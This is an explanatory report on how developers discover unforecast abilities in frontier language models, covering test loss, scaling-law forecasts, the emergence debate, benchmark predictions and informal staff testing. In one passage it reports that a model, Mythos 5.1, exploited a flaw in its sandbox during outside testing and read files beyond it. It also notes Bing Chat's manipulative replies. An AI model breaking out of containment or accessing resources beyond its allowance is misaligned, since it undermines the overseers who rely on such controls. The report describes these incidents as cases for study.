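# Capability Surprises in Frontier Language Models: How Developers Find Out What Their Systems Can Do

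## What a developer knows about a model when training ends

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell a single model for many uses, from translation and programming to mathematical research. The model acquires these abilities by training on enormous amounts of text. Engineers do not program them individually, so the developer has to find out after training which ones the model has.

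A *capability* is a task that a model can do when used in some feasible way, whether or not anyone has tried it. A *capability surprise* is the discovery that a model can do something its developer had not forecast or had not tested for. The most consequential surprises involve *frontier models*, general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

### Pretraining and post-training

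The first and largest stage of training is *pretraining*. The developer collects text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training program then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of the connections inside its network, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in similar contexts. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

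Models pick up skills in arithmetic and in understanding the motives of fictional characters, although this procedure explicitly targets neither. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, explains that they do so because accurate prediction depends on these skills. A model predicting what a character will say next does better if it tracks what that character wants and knows. Nolfi adds that skills less directly linked to prediction are less likely to appear, but nobody has a way to measure how direct a link is.

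Some abilities are linked only very indirectly to a model's training. Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It* describes a demonstration from March 2023 in which the philosopher Raphaël Millière gave GPT, OpenAI's model, a program for computing the 83rd Fibonacci number. GPT produced the right result without any outside tool to run the code. It answered wrongly when he asked for the number directly, so it was probably not repeating a number from its training text. Other researchers confirmed the ability but found that it broke down on more complex calculations.

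Pretraining produces a *base model*, which is awkward to use. In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) notes that a base model tends to continue an instruction as if it were the opening of a document instead of carrying it out. Developers then use *post-training* to make the model follow instructions, reason at length or refuse requests, so the model they know at the end of pretraining will still change. They train it to imitate good answers from human writers, reinforce the kinds of response that human judges prefer, and, in mathematics and programming, reward correct answers, which a computer can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from the extra computing power that models use while working on an answer.

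### What test loss measures

The standard gauge of pretraining is *test loss*, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in that text, the model incurs a penalty that depends on the probability *p* it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log₂ *p*. A probability of one half costs 1 bit, a probability of one eighth costs 3 bits, and certainty costs nothing. Test loss is the average over all *N* tokens:

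L = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

A lower test loss is better, and developers can forecast it well with a *scaling law*, a fitted curve that relates test loss to model size, data and computing power.

Test loss is an average over all the tokens in the test text, so it can hide a new capability. Suppose one token in every 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that learns to add might raise its probability for those tokens from one in a thousand to near certainty, which cuts the loss on each from about ten bits to almost none. The average would fall by 0.0001 bits, and nobody would notice the change on a graph.

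*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point by comparing performance on a single task to daily weather, which is less predictable than seasonal averages. Any one task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over. On three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters (another word for weights) got under 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Researchers call an ability *emergent* when, by the score used, it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones.

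There is some evidence that the loss determines a model's abilities, even though it does not show what they are. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports that runs of different sizes and training recipes fall on a single curve when average accuracy on five *benchmarks* (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models) is plotted against loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a stronger principle from earlier work, that models with equal loss have equal capabilities as long as the pretraining data stay the same. This includes capabilities that are hard to know in advance.

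The condition about data matters a lot. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. Among publicly available models, they also found pairs with the same loss but different scores on exam questions. Further training also weakens the link between loss and performance. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ in a single pretraining setting, and in some comparisons the model with the lower pretraining loss did worse after further training.

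Even if the principle held without exception, it would help a developer only when somebody had already tested a model with the same loss. A new frontier model normally has a lower loss than anything its developer has trained before, so the developer has no such model to compare it with. The developer also cannot simply extend the trend on each task, because as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, according to an earlier count that Lourie and colleagues cite.

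### The mystery box

Bowman, who worked at New York University and at Anthropic, wrote *Eight Things* in early 2023 as a survey of views that, as far as he could tell, were fairly widely shared among the people building these models. According to two of his eight points, more investment predictably yields a more capable model, but the specific behaviours that come with it emerge unpredictably. A laboratory that pays for the next large training run is therefore, in Bowman's phrase, "buying a mystery box". It can count on valuable new abilities, but it cannot say with much confidence which ones they will be or what preparations it needs to release them responsibly.

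Developers now aim post-training at chosen fields such as mathematics and programming, which largely explains progress there. But this targeted training accounts for only some of the capabilities that models gain. For example, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model to exploit security flaws, a skill at which an earlier model had scored near zero.

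A language model accepts any text as input, and Ganguli and colleagues observe that an ability may stay unknown until someone happens to supply an input that calls for it. They think that creators and users may be unaware of most of what a trained model can do. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) consider exhaustive testing nearly impossible because there are so many tasks at which a model might excel. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who thinks that some abilities come to light only once a million people have the model. What a model can do also depends on its tools, since a model with a search engine or a calculator can do more than the same model alone.

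Bowman warns that a model's failure on one *prompt*, the text a person gives it to get a response, is poor evidence that it lacks the skill, because the same request often succeeds when reworded. One success is not strong evidence of a general skill either, since the model may have memorised that example. The usual worry is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. On balance, Bowman trusts positive results from well-designed tests much more than negative ones. This fits the definition of a capability, since one feasible method that works is enough to establish it, while repeated failures don't rule out methods that haven't been tried.

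### Four kinds of capability surprise

Developers get caught out in different ways, and the remedy depends on which way it was.

- The developer did not forecast the ability. OpenAI appears to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that the model could learn practical tasks from a handful of examples in its prompt, according to Bowman.
- The developer forecast the ability but had no test fit to measure it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company calls its test of running online influence campaigns inconclusive, because the model's scores had apparently reached the test's ceiling and the people it had to influence were simulated.
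- A test existed, but the testers prompted the model badly. GPT-3 failed whole categories of mathematics problems that it could do once users asked it to reason step by step.
- People saw the ability and misjudged its importance. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had independently made major research contributions, and on checking, the contributions proved real but smaller than first thought, or different in shape. The passage is from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, as quoted in the online post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*.

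The last two cases fit the definition of a capability surprise only if it is read a little broadly. A poor prompt can leave a developer as ignorant as no test at all, and in the Mythos Preview case nobody had yet tested the size of the contribution. That case also shows that the error can be an overestimate.

One ability can belong to several of these kinds. Step-by-step reasoning in GPT-3, for example, was both unforecast and hidden by ordinary prompts. The distinction is still useful, because better forecasting would not have solved the mathematics problems, nor would better prompting have fixed the influence test. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is a separate skill, called *elicitation*. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a model did on a test and what it does when used better.

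A developer may never train a model to find security flaws but still expect it to gain that skill as it gets better at programming. Whether an ability was a surprise depends on what the developer expected, not on what it trained the model to do, and outsiders can rarely check those expectations unless the developer wrote down its forecast beforehand.

Two other kinds of surprise fall outside the subject of this report. One is a product's popularity, which is a fact about its users. The model behind ChatGPT would have had the same abilities at launch even if the product had drawn a tenth of its audience.

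A model's behaviour is also distinct from its capabilities, though the two are harder to separate. Microsoft's Bing Chat startled early users in 2023 with bizarre and manipulative replies even though, as Bowman notes, the system had gone through extensive testing. Those users learned how it tended to act rather than what tasks it could do. A single incident can involve both. Anthropic reports that during outside testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment meant to contain it, and read files beyond it. Exploiting flaws is a capability, which Anthropic's security tests measure directly. Using that capability against its own sandbox is behaviour, and the company discusses the incident in its alignment assessment, which examines whether the model acts as its makers intend.

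### Why the answer is urgent

Frontier developers train, test and sell models in quick succession, so they don't have years to find out what each one can do. A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports the tests made on a model before release. In 2026, Anthropic published three of them in under five months. The first, published on 7 April, covered Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic called its most capable frontier model to date. By late June Anthropic (2026) had issued the second, for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The third followed on 1 September and covered the 5.1 versions, which Anthropic again called its most capable.

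If tests miss a useful ability, customers do not hear of it, or a competitor shows it first. The developer may also release a model with a dangerous ability and without the safeguards it calls for, since, as Anderljung and colleagues stress, a company cannot design protection against a specific harm it does not know its model can do. Restrictions added later do not help if the developer has published the model's weights, because it cannot recall downloaded copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. It also describes an "evaluation gap", in which results from pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world.

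Ganguli and colleagues explained in 2022 why the pressure to train large models would persist. Loss is the one thing developers can forecast, and because they can forecast it, a large training run looks like a sound investment and attracts funding. Whoever tests the finished model then has to discover the capabilities that developers couldn't predict.

That work usually happens in the order of the sections below. It starts before training, with forecasts from smaller models. Once a usable version exists, the developer's own staff try it on whatever interests them. They then give *informal demonstrations*, live showings to colleagues or visitors without a fixed protocol. Outsiders then test the model for weeks or months, partly by *red teaming*, which means trying to make it do harmful or unwanted things. Researchers revisit the weak results with better elicitation, and they give the model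 unsolved problems, whose answers it cannot have memorised. Finally, somebody weighs the findings and decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with what restrictions.

In practice the stages overlap. Anthropic takes snapshots of a model at various points during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, so testers can begin before the final model exists. Users continue to find abilities long after release.

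## Forecasting abilities before the model is trained

Developers start estimating a model's abilities before they train it. A frontier training run costs too much to repeat, so engineers first train a series of much smaller models by the same method and measure each one. They fit a curve to the measurements and extend it to the size of the model they plan to build. This works only if the curve keeps its shape beyond the sizes they measured.

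### Forecasting the loss

Test loss is the measure best suited to forecasting. Ganguli and colleagues compare model size, data and length of training to the ingredients of a chemical reaction. The loss falls steadily when a developer increases all three together, but a shortage of one limits the gain from the others. When the proportions are right, the measured loss follows a simple curve very closely over several orders of magnitude.

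OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of this kind for a frontier model. The curve had the form

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

where L is the loss, C is the computing power spent on training, and a, b and c are constants that the engineers fit to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows. The constant c is the loss that remains however much computing power the developer spends, because text is never fully predictable.

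Such a curve falls slowly. With an invented value of −0.05 for b, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the first term by about 0.89, and a ten-thousandfold increase multiplies it by about 0.63. If a small model has a loss of 2.0 bits per token, of which 1.0 is irreducible, the forecast for a model with 10,000 times the computing power is about 1.63 bits.

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's internal code, which was not in the training data, by extrapolating from small models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The engineers made the forecast shortly after the main run started, without using any partial results from it, and the actual loss was very close to the forecast. Part of the motive was that such a large run is impractical to tune by trial and error, so the team needed methods that behaved the same way at every size.

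Outsiders cannot redo the calculation because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. The graphs in the report show computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### Forecasting a coding test

A forecast of the loss on code does not tell anyone which programs the model will be able to write. OpenAI therefore tried to forecast results on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems in Python. A model can give a different answer each time it tries a problem, so its *pass rate* on that problem is the share of attempts that work. The team found an approximate power law here too:

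−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α·C⁻ᵏ

The left side is the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem, averaged over a set of problems P, with the sign reversed. It is zero for a model that always passes and large for one that rarely does. On the right, α and k are positive constants, so this number shrinks as computing power grows.

A smooth decline in the number can mean a large change for users. Suppose k is 0.1, again an invented value. A thousandfold increase in computing power then halves the left side. With natural logarithms, if the left side falls from 1.6 to 0.8, the typical pass rate rises from about 20% to about 45%.

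For this forecast, the small models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The team registered its predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets based on how the smaller models had done. The prediction for the third-easiest bucket was very accurate. Most of the others were almost as good, with the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

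The 15 missing problems are probably a more serious limitation than the missed bucket. Very low pass rates are hard or impossible to estimate, since ordinary testing can't distinguish a model that succeeds once in a million tries from one that never succeeds. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once in a large number of attempts. As a result, the method can forecast only the growth of abilities that small models already show to some degree, which leaves out the abilities most likely to surprise a developer.

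On at least one task, extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong forecast for GPT-4. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that certain capabilities remain hard to predict, and it planned to register forecasts for a wider range of them before future large training runs.

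### Abilities that appear suddenly

Ganguli and colleagues had described this combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities a year earlier. A forecaster who had only the smaller GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit addition would have predicted accuracy near zero for the largest model, which reached 80%.

Other models also improved sharply at large sizes after improving little at smaller ones. DeepMind's Gopher was tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing earns 25%. Every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the full version, with 280 billion, scored 60%. In a series of Google models that write programs, the 68-billion-parameter model solved 6% of problems and the 138-billion-parameter model solved 13%, although the previous hundredfold increase in size had brought little improvement.

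*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases in which performance stays close to chance until the model reaches some threshold of scale and then climbs well above it. The paper called these "emergent abilities", and the name stuck. By its definition, nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

The threshold also varies between model families. Performance on a set of arithmetic problems rose sharply at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA, a Google model. Wei and colleagues add that better data might make an ability appear in a smaller model, so a developer can't assume that a threshold from someone else's model will apply to its own.

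Test scores that stay flat as models grow can mislead experts. One case is Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands a word's meaning in different sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even at its largest size. Its developers suspected that the cause was the model's design or its training to predict the next token, and they proposed building a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which kept GPT-3's general design, and it scored above chance at 540 billion parameters. Increasing scale had worked, although GPT-3's results had given no reason to expect that.

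### The objection about scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered a simpler explanation. It found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed for BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules. One rule gives a point only if the model's output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option. Neither gives partial credit, so a model can get steadily closer to the right answer without scoring any points until it gets the answer right.

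Suppose that an answer consists of L tokens, that the model gets each token right with probability p, and that errors on different tokens are independent. Then

probability that the whole answer is right = pᴸ

average number of wrong tokens = L(1 − p)

The second quantity falls in a straight line as p rises, while the first stays near zero for a long time and then shoots up. For an answer of ten tokens the figures are:

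| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

From the first row to the second, the model's errors fall from five to two, but its exact-match score rises by only 11 points. Removing about two more errors by the last row raises the score by another 79 points. The model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

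Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models of the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. For longer answers, exact-match scores jumped as model size increased, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. They then wrote enough additional test questions to measure very low success rates, and found that even the smallest model was above chance on exact match, though by too little for the original test to detect.

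They also made jumps disappear in LaMDA by replacing the multiple-choice score with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. They then created jumps in small networks that reconstruct images. These networks improve gradually, but an "emergent" ability appears if a researcher counts only the images reconstructed to within a chosen error.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" assumes that errors in different digits are independent, but acknowledges that this is false because one wrong digit affects the next. It concludes that some abilities previously reported as emergent were products of the analysis, and states that this does not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

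### Does a smooth curve help?

The objection explains the shape of many graphs, but whether it removes the surprise depends on what someone needs to know. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei replies that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. An accountant can't use a total with one wrong digit in ten, and a program that fails to run because of one wrong symbol is no more useful.

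In principle, a developer can still use the smooth curve of accuracy per token to forecast when a model will succeed at a task. For example, the model will get a ten-token answer right half the time once its accuracy per token reaches about 0.933. But the exponent that produces the jump also magnifies any error in the forecast. If the forecast accuracy is 0.95, give or take 0.03, the success rate could be anywhere from 43% to 82% for a ten-token answer, and from 0.02% to 13% for a 100-token answer. The tasks that matter most in a frontier model, such as writing a long program, tend to require much longer answers than that.

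Wei and colleagues had already looked at a smoother measure, the models' loss on the correct answer. On six BIG-Bench tasks, small models' loss kept improving while their scores stayed near chance. There was hidden progress, as the objection says, but the researchers could not use the loss to predict the scale at which scores would rise sharply. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the Stanford group's paper doesn't explain how to predict which measures will improve abruptly, or when.

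Some jumps also remain when the scoring rule changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models saved at different points in training on MMLU and on C-Eval, another multiple-choice benchmark. Performance starts to improve only once pretraining loss drops below a certain value, whether the score is accuracy, the probability of the correct answer or the Brier score. This conflicts with the LaMDA result, in which the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

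*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports experiments on addition with models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Their scores on sums of unfamiliar length fell into separate clusters, and the clusters remained under a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. If frontier models behave the same way, even a perfect scaling law could give only the probability that a particular training run will produce the ability. Testing this directly would require training a frontier model many times, which nobody can afford.

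By November 2026 the dispute was partly settled. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, finds that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others. Researchers have since seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations during a single training run. They still do not know which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model.

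For developers, the most useful part of the Stanford work is probably its advice on measurement. A score of zero on 100 questions is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, and testing small models on many thousands of questions can reveal the start of a performance curve. OpenAI's HumanEval forecast used a similar approach, with many attempts and an average of logarithms instead of a simple score. However, larger tests and better scoring rules only help with abilities that developers have thought to test.

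### Predicting benchmark scores

Predicting a model's benchmark score from its loss is difficult even when the task is known and has a standard benchmark. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined where predictability is lost, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They started from the model's loss on the correct answer to each question and followed the calculation to the final score.

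On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the probability a model assigns to the correct option tracks computing power well. The correlation between the two is above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing this probability with those of the other options reduces that share to about 40%, and turning the probabilities into right and wrong answers reduces it further.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.20 and its strongest rival 0.10, while a larger model gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the correct option a higher probability. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale, which ordinary scaling laws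 don't cover. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options. In the "mirage" paper, using the Brier score made jumps disappear, so a curve can apparently be smoother without being predictable.

Researchers who look across many tasks get mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good overall predictability. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly enough to fit a simple scaling law. On the other 28, performance fell with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or followed no trend.

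They also found that small experimental choices can change the result. On a question-answering test called CoQA, one training dataset looked better than another when the team measured loss on web text, but worse when it measured loss on computer code. A second study used slightly different methods and included ten of the same tasks. On one of them, a test of common sense, performance went up and down in the first study but followed a clear scaling law in the second. Differences as minor as the number of answer choices may have been responsible.

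This evidence comes from two projects, and the second used models of at most a billion parameters. A frontier developer that controls its own data and methods could forecast better, and Lourie and colleagues think that improved techniques may overcome the difficulty. Until then, they advise checking that a scaling law holds for the particular task and set-up before relying on it.

Two later papers report more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to the training budget, without predicting the loss first. Accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows the resulting law, and an extension covers coding tests in which the model gets repeated attempts. This is compatible with the count of 18 in 46, since a law can hold on these benchmarks and fail on many other tasks.

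*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network, rather than one formula for every task, to predict a model's later accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network is trained on the records of many openly available models, so it learns the various shapes that progress can take. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic scaling laws, which assume an S-shaped curve. It also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen in training.

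An average error of 2% is good enough for many planning decisions, but it does not rule out surprises, because an average over 66 tasks can be low even if the forecast is badly wrong on one or two. The network also extrapolates from earlier scores, and a long run of zeros provides little information about later ones. All of these methods forecast the results of pretraining, but a growing share of improvement comes from post-training and from the computing power that models use while answering.

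### How recent forecasts turned out

People outside the laboratories usually cannot see the small training runs, so they extrapolate from published benchmark scores over time rather than over computing power. Their forecasts therefore include the effects of post-training. Older AI forecasts have a poor record. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an analysis of 95 predictions from before 2015, in which expert predictions contradicted one another and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are easier to score because they name a benchmark, a number and a date.

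Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 people who took a survey about the year ahead. Most were fairly junior AI professionals, and as a group they expected fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores his own forecasts alongside those of other groups. Todd writes about AI progress and made formal predictions as a member of a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

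| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics with checkable answers | 40% by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software | 88% by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 80.9% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 60% by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 72.6% |
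| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 62% by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 82% |
| FrontierMath | As above | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Programming | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |

The survey's median forecasts were good overall and least accurate on Cybench. Epoch AI suggests two reasons, based on explanations that some forecasters gave. Some had judged the test to be hard without extrapolating the existing trend. Many also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores, so part of the error may have been about disclosure rather than capability.

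The same people did worse when asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during the year. They gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. One event does not prove a 30% forecast wrong, but their explanations were more clearly mistaken, because many had not expected models to give meaningful help to people without expert training.

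Todd's FrontierMath forecast was much too low. He expected AI systems to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They had already reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. Although he was more optimistic than most forecasters, his prediction for the end of 2026 was lower than the survey's median forecast for 2025, which was made months earlier and proved almost exactly right.

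Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would continue at the new rate or return to the old one, so he often chose a figure about halfway between, but the faster trend continued. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If a benchmark score is growing by a constant factor, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who expects two more percentage points each time will guess far too low. He corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

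His wider comparison covers 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

Some forecasts predicted much faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as their scenario predicted. In July 2026 they revised this to about 75%, based on a preliminary analysis. The scenario was still more accurate than many forecasts that sounded more cautious.

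Forecasts can also prove wrong very quickly. On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third among the 421 people in the survey, predicted the year's progress in software engineering. She used the *time horizon* measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, where she now works. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by the hours a human expert would need, that it completes about half the time. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, and she raised that to 24 because progress might have sped up.

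Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, withdrew the forecast less than two months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the model could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra thought METR might struggle to create tasks hard enough to measure the horizon for the rest of 2026, in which case nobody could properly score her new forecast.

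The largest error in Todd's review concerns mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed on when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar reward each. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, and Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it. He had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. He had not expected FrontierMath scores to rise so fast. He had also thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea, and a correct forecast of those scores would not have corrected this second mistake.

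## First trials by the developer's own staff

Forecasts cover only the abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Employees can look for others by using the model, usually without a scoring rule and often without keeping a record. This is the easiest way to learn about a new model, and it has led to some important discoveries, but the employees' impressions are hard to check afterwards.

### A guess and a quick test

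Alec Radford created the first GPT model with colleagues at OpenAI. In a WIRED profile of the company by Steven Levy, excerpted by Longreads, he describes testing the model late one night at the office. He kept naming things he was "pretty sure" the model couldn't do. Each time, he quickly wrote a test, and the model could "kind of" do it.

Levy tells the story after describing GPT-1, which had only 117 million parameters. The team had trained it on 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels, and refined it on questions and answers from the website Quora and passages from school exams. It could still do some tasks it had not been trained on. Researchers call this *zero-shot* performance, because the model has seen no examples of the task.

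Radford's habit has an advantage over casual browsing because he named the task before the model produced anything, so each test was a prediction that could turn out wrong. Someone who browses a model's outputs for interesting ones will nearly always find some, and can decide afterwards what counts as a success. Radford also wrote each test as code, which makes it easy to repeat on the next model.

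A partial success on a quick test means more when the answers are hard to guess. On a 20-question test with four possible answers per question, five correct answers are no better than guessing. But if the model has to write the answers itself, guesses would almost never succeed, so even two correct answers may reveal a new capability. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model that answers a tenth of such questions correctly on average will still get all 20 wrong about 12% of the time.

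### Shared channels and hackathons

One person can test only the tasks they think of. Andrew Mayne, a novelist who became OpenAI's first prompt engineer, recalls in *Hackathons and Model Capabilities* that the company tested a wider range of tasks by letting staff explore new models together.

One method was to put a model into Slack, a workplace chat service, and invite people to play with it. Mayne especially enjoyed this in the early days of DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, when participants could watch imaginative colleagues ask for anything from artistic styles to complex objects. He writes that however creative he was, he could not compete with a group of people trying different things at once.

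The other method was the hackathon, a short event at which employees build something with the model and present it. Mayne believes he was the first to notice that a GPT-3 model could use Mermaid, a software library that turns written instructions into diagrams. He had it draw a flowchart of an attention mechanism, a component of language models. Other experiments produced spreadsheets, simple drawings and files for 3D printing. The first printing file he got from a GPT-3 model described a plain block, which he printed. For GPT-4, he set up a loop in which the model kept inventing small applications and writing the code for them. He ended up with about a hundred, including internet radios and image editors, but he considered none of them important in itself.

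The results of these trials are easy to check, since a diagram either appears or doesn't, and a printer either accepts a file or rejects it. But successes are easy to overinterpret. Mayne took the diagrams as a sign that the model understood that things could be above, below or beside one another. Mermaid diagrams are weak evidence of this, because the model only lists the boxes and the arrows between them, and the Mermaid library positions them. A drawing format that requires the model to give the coordinates itself is a better test of spatial understanding.

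Mayne wanted a text-only model to play tic-tac-toe, but at first it could not keep track of the board. After many attempts, he found that the format mattered a lot, and that the model did better when he left no empty spaces and drew the grid with dashes and vertical bars. Someone who had stopped after the first layout would have concluded that the model couldn't play.

### How GPT-3's coding came to light

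The best-documented discovery from this period is that GPT-3 could write computer code. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research when GPT-3 was developed, told a conference in February 2023 that the company had found unanticipated abilities while training the model, such as speaking Italian and programming in Python, according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. After the release, OpenAI learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded from this that a developer could build a model that is very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

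According to *Improving AI*, an interview (Amodei and Midha, 2023), OpenAI had made no special effort to teach the model Python. The company had collected text from the web, and staff later found that perhaps 0.1% to 1% of it was Python. The programs the model wrote were very simple, and Amodei thought it could have memorised much of them. But it could also handle new situations and produce code that did not exist on GitHub, the main website where programmers publish their work. This surprised him because the conventional view was that language models couldn't reason at all.

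Amodei does not name the user whose tweet he remembered, but it was probably Sharif Shameem, whose tweet of 13 July 2020 AIhub reproduces. Shameem had built an app in which a person described the layout of a web page and GPT-3 wrote the code for it. Two samples in the prompt were enough to show the model what he wanted. Dynamically Typed's *GPT-3 demos* adds that he later got it to produce working applications as well as layouts.

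OpenAI's staff had therefore found that GPT-3 could program, but not how far that ability extended. Writing a web page is not very different from writing a simple Python script, but an outsider working on a different project was the first to try it.

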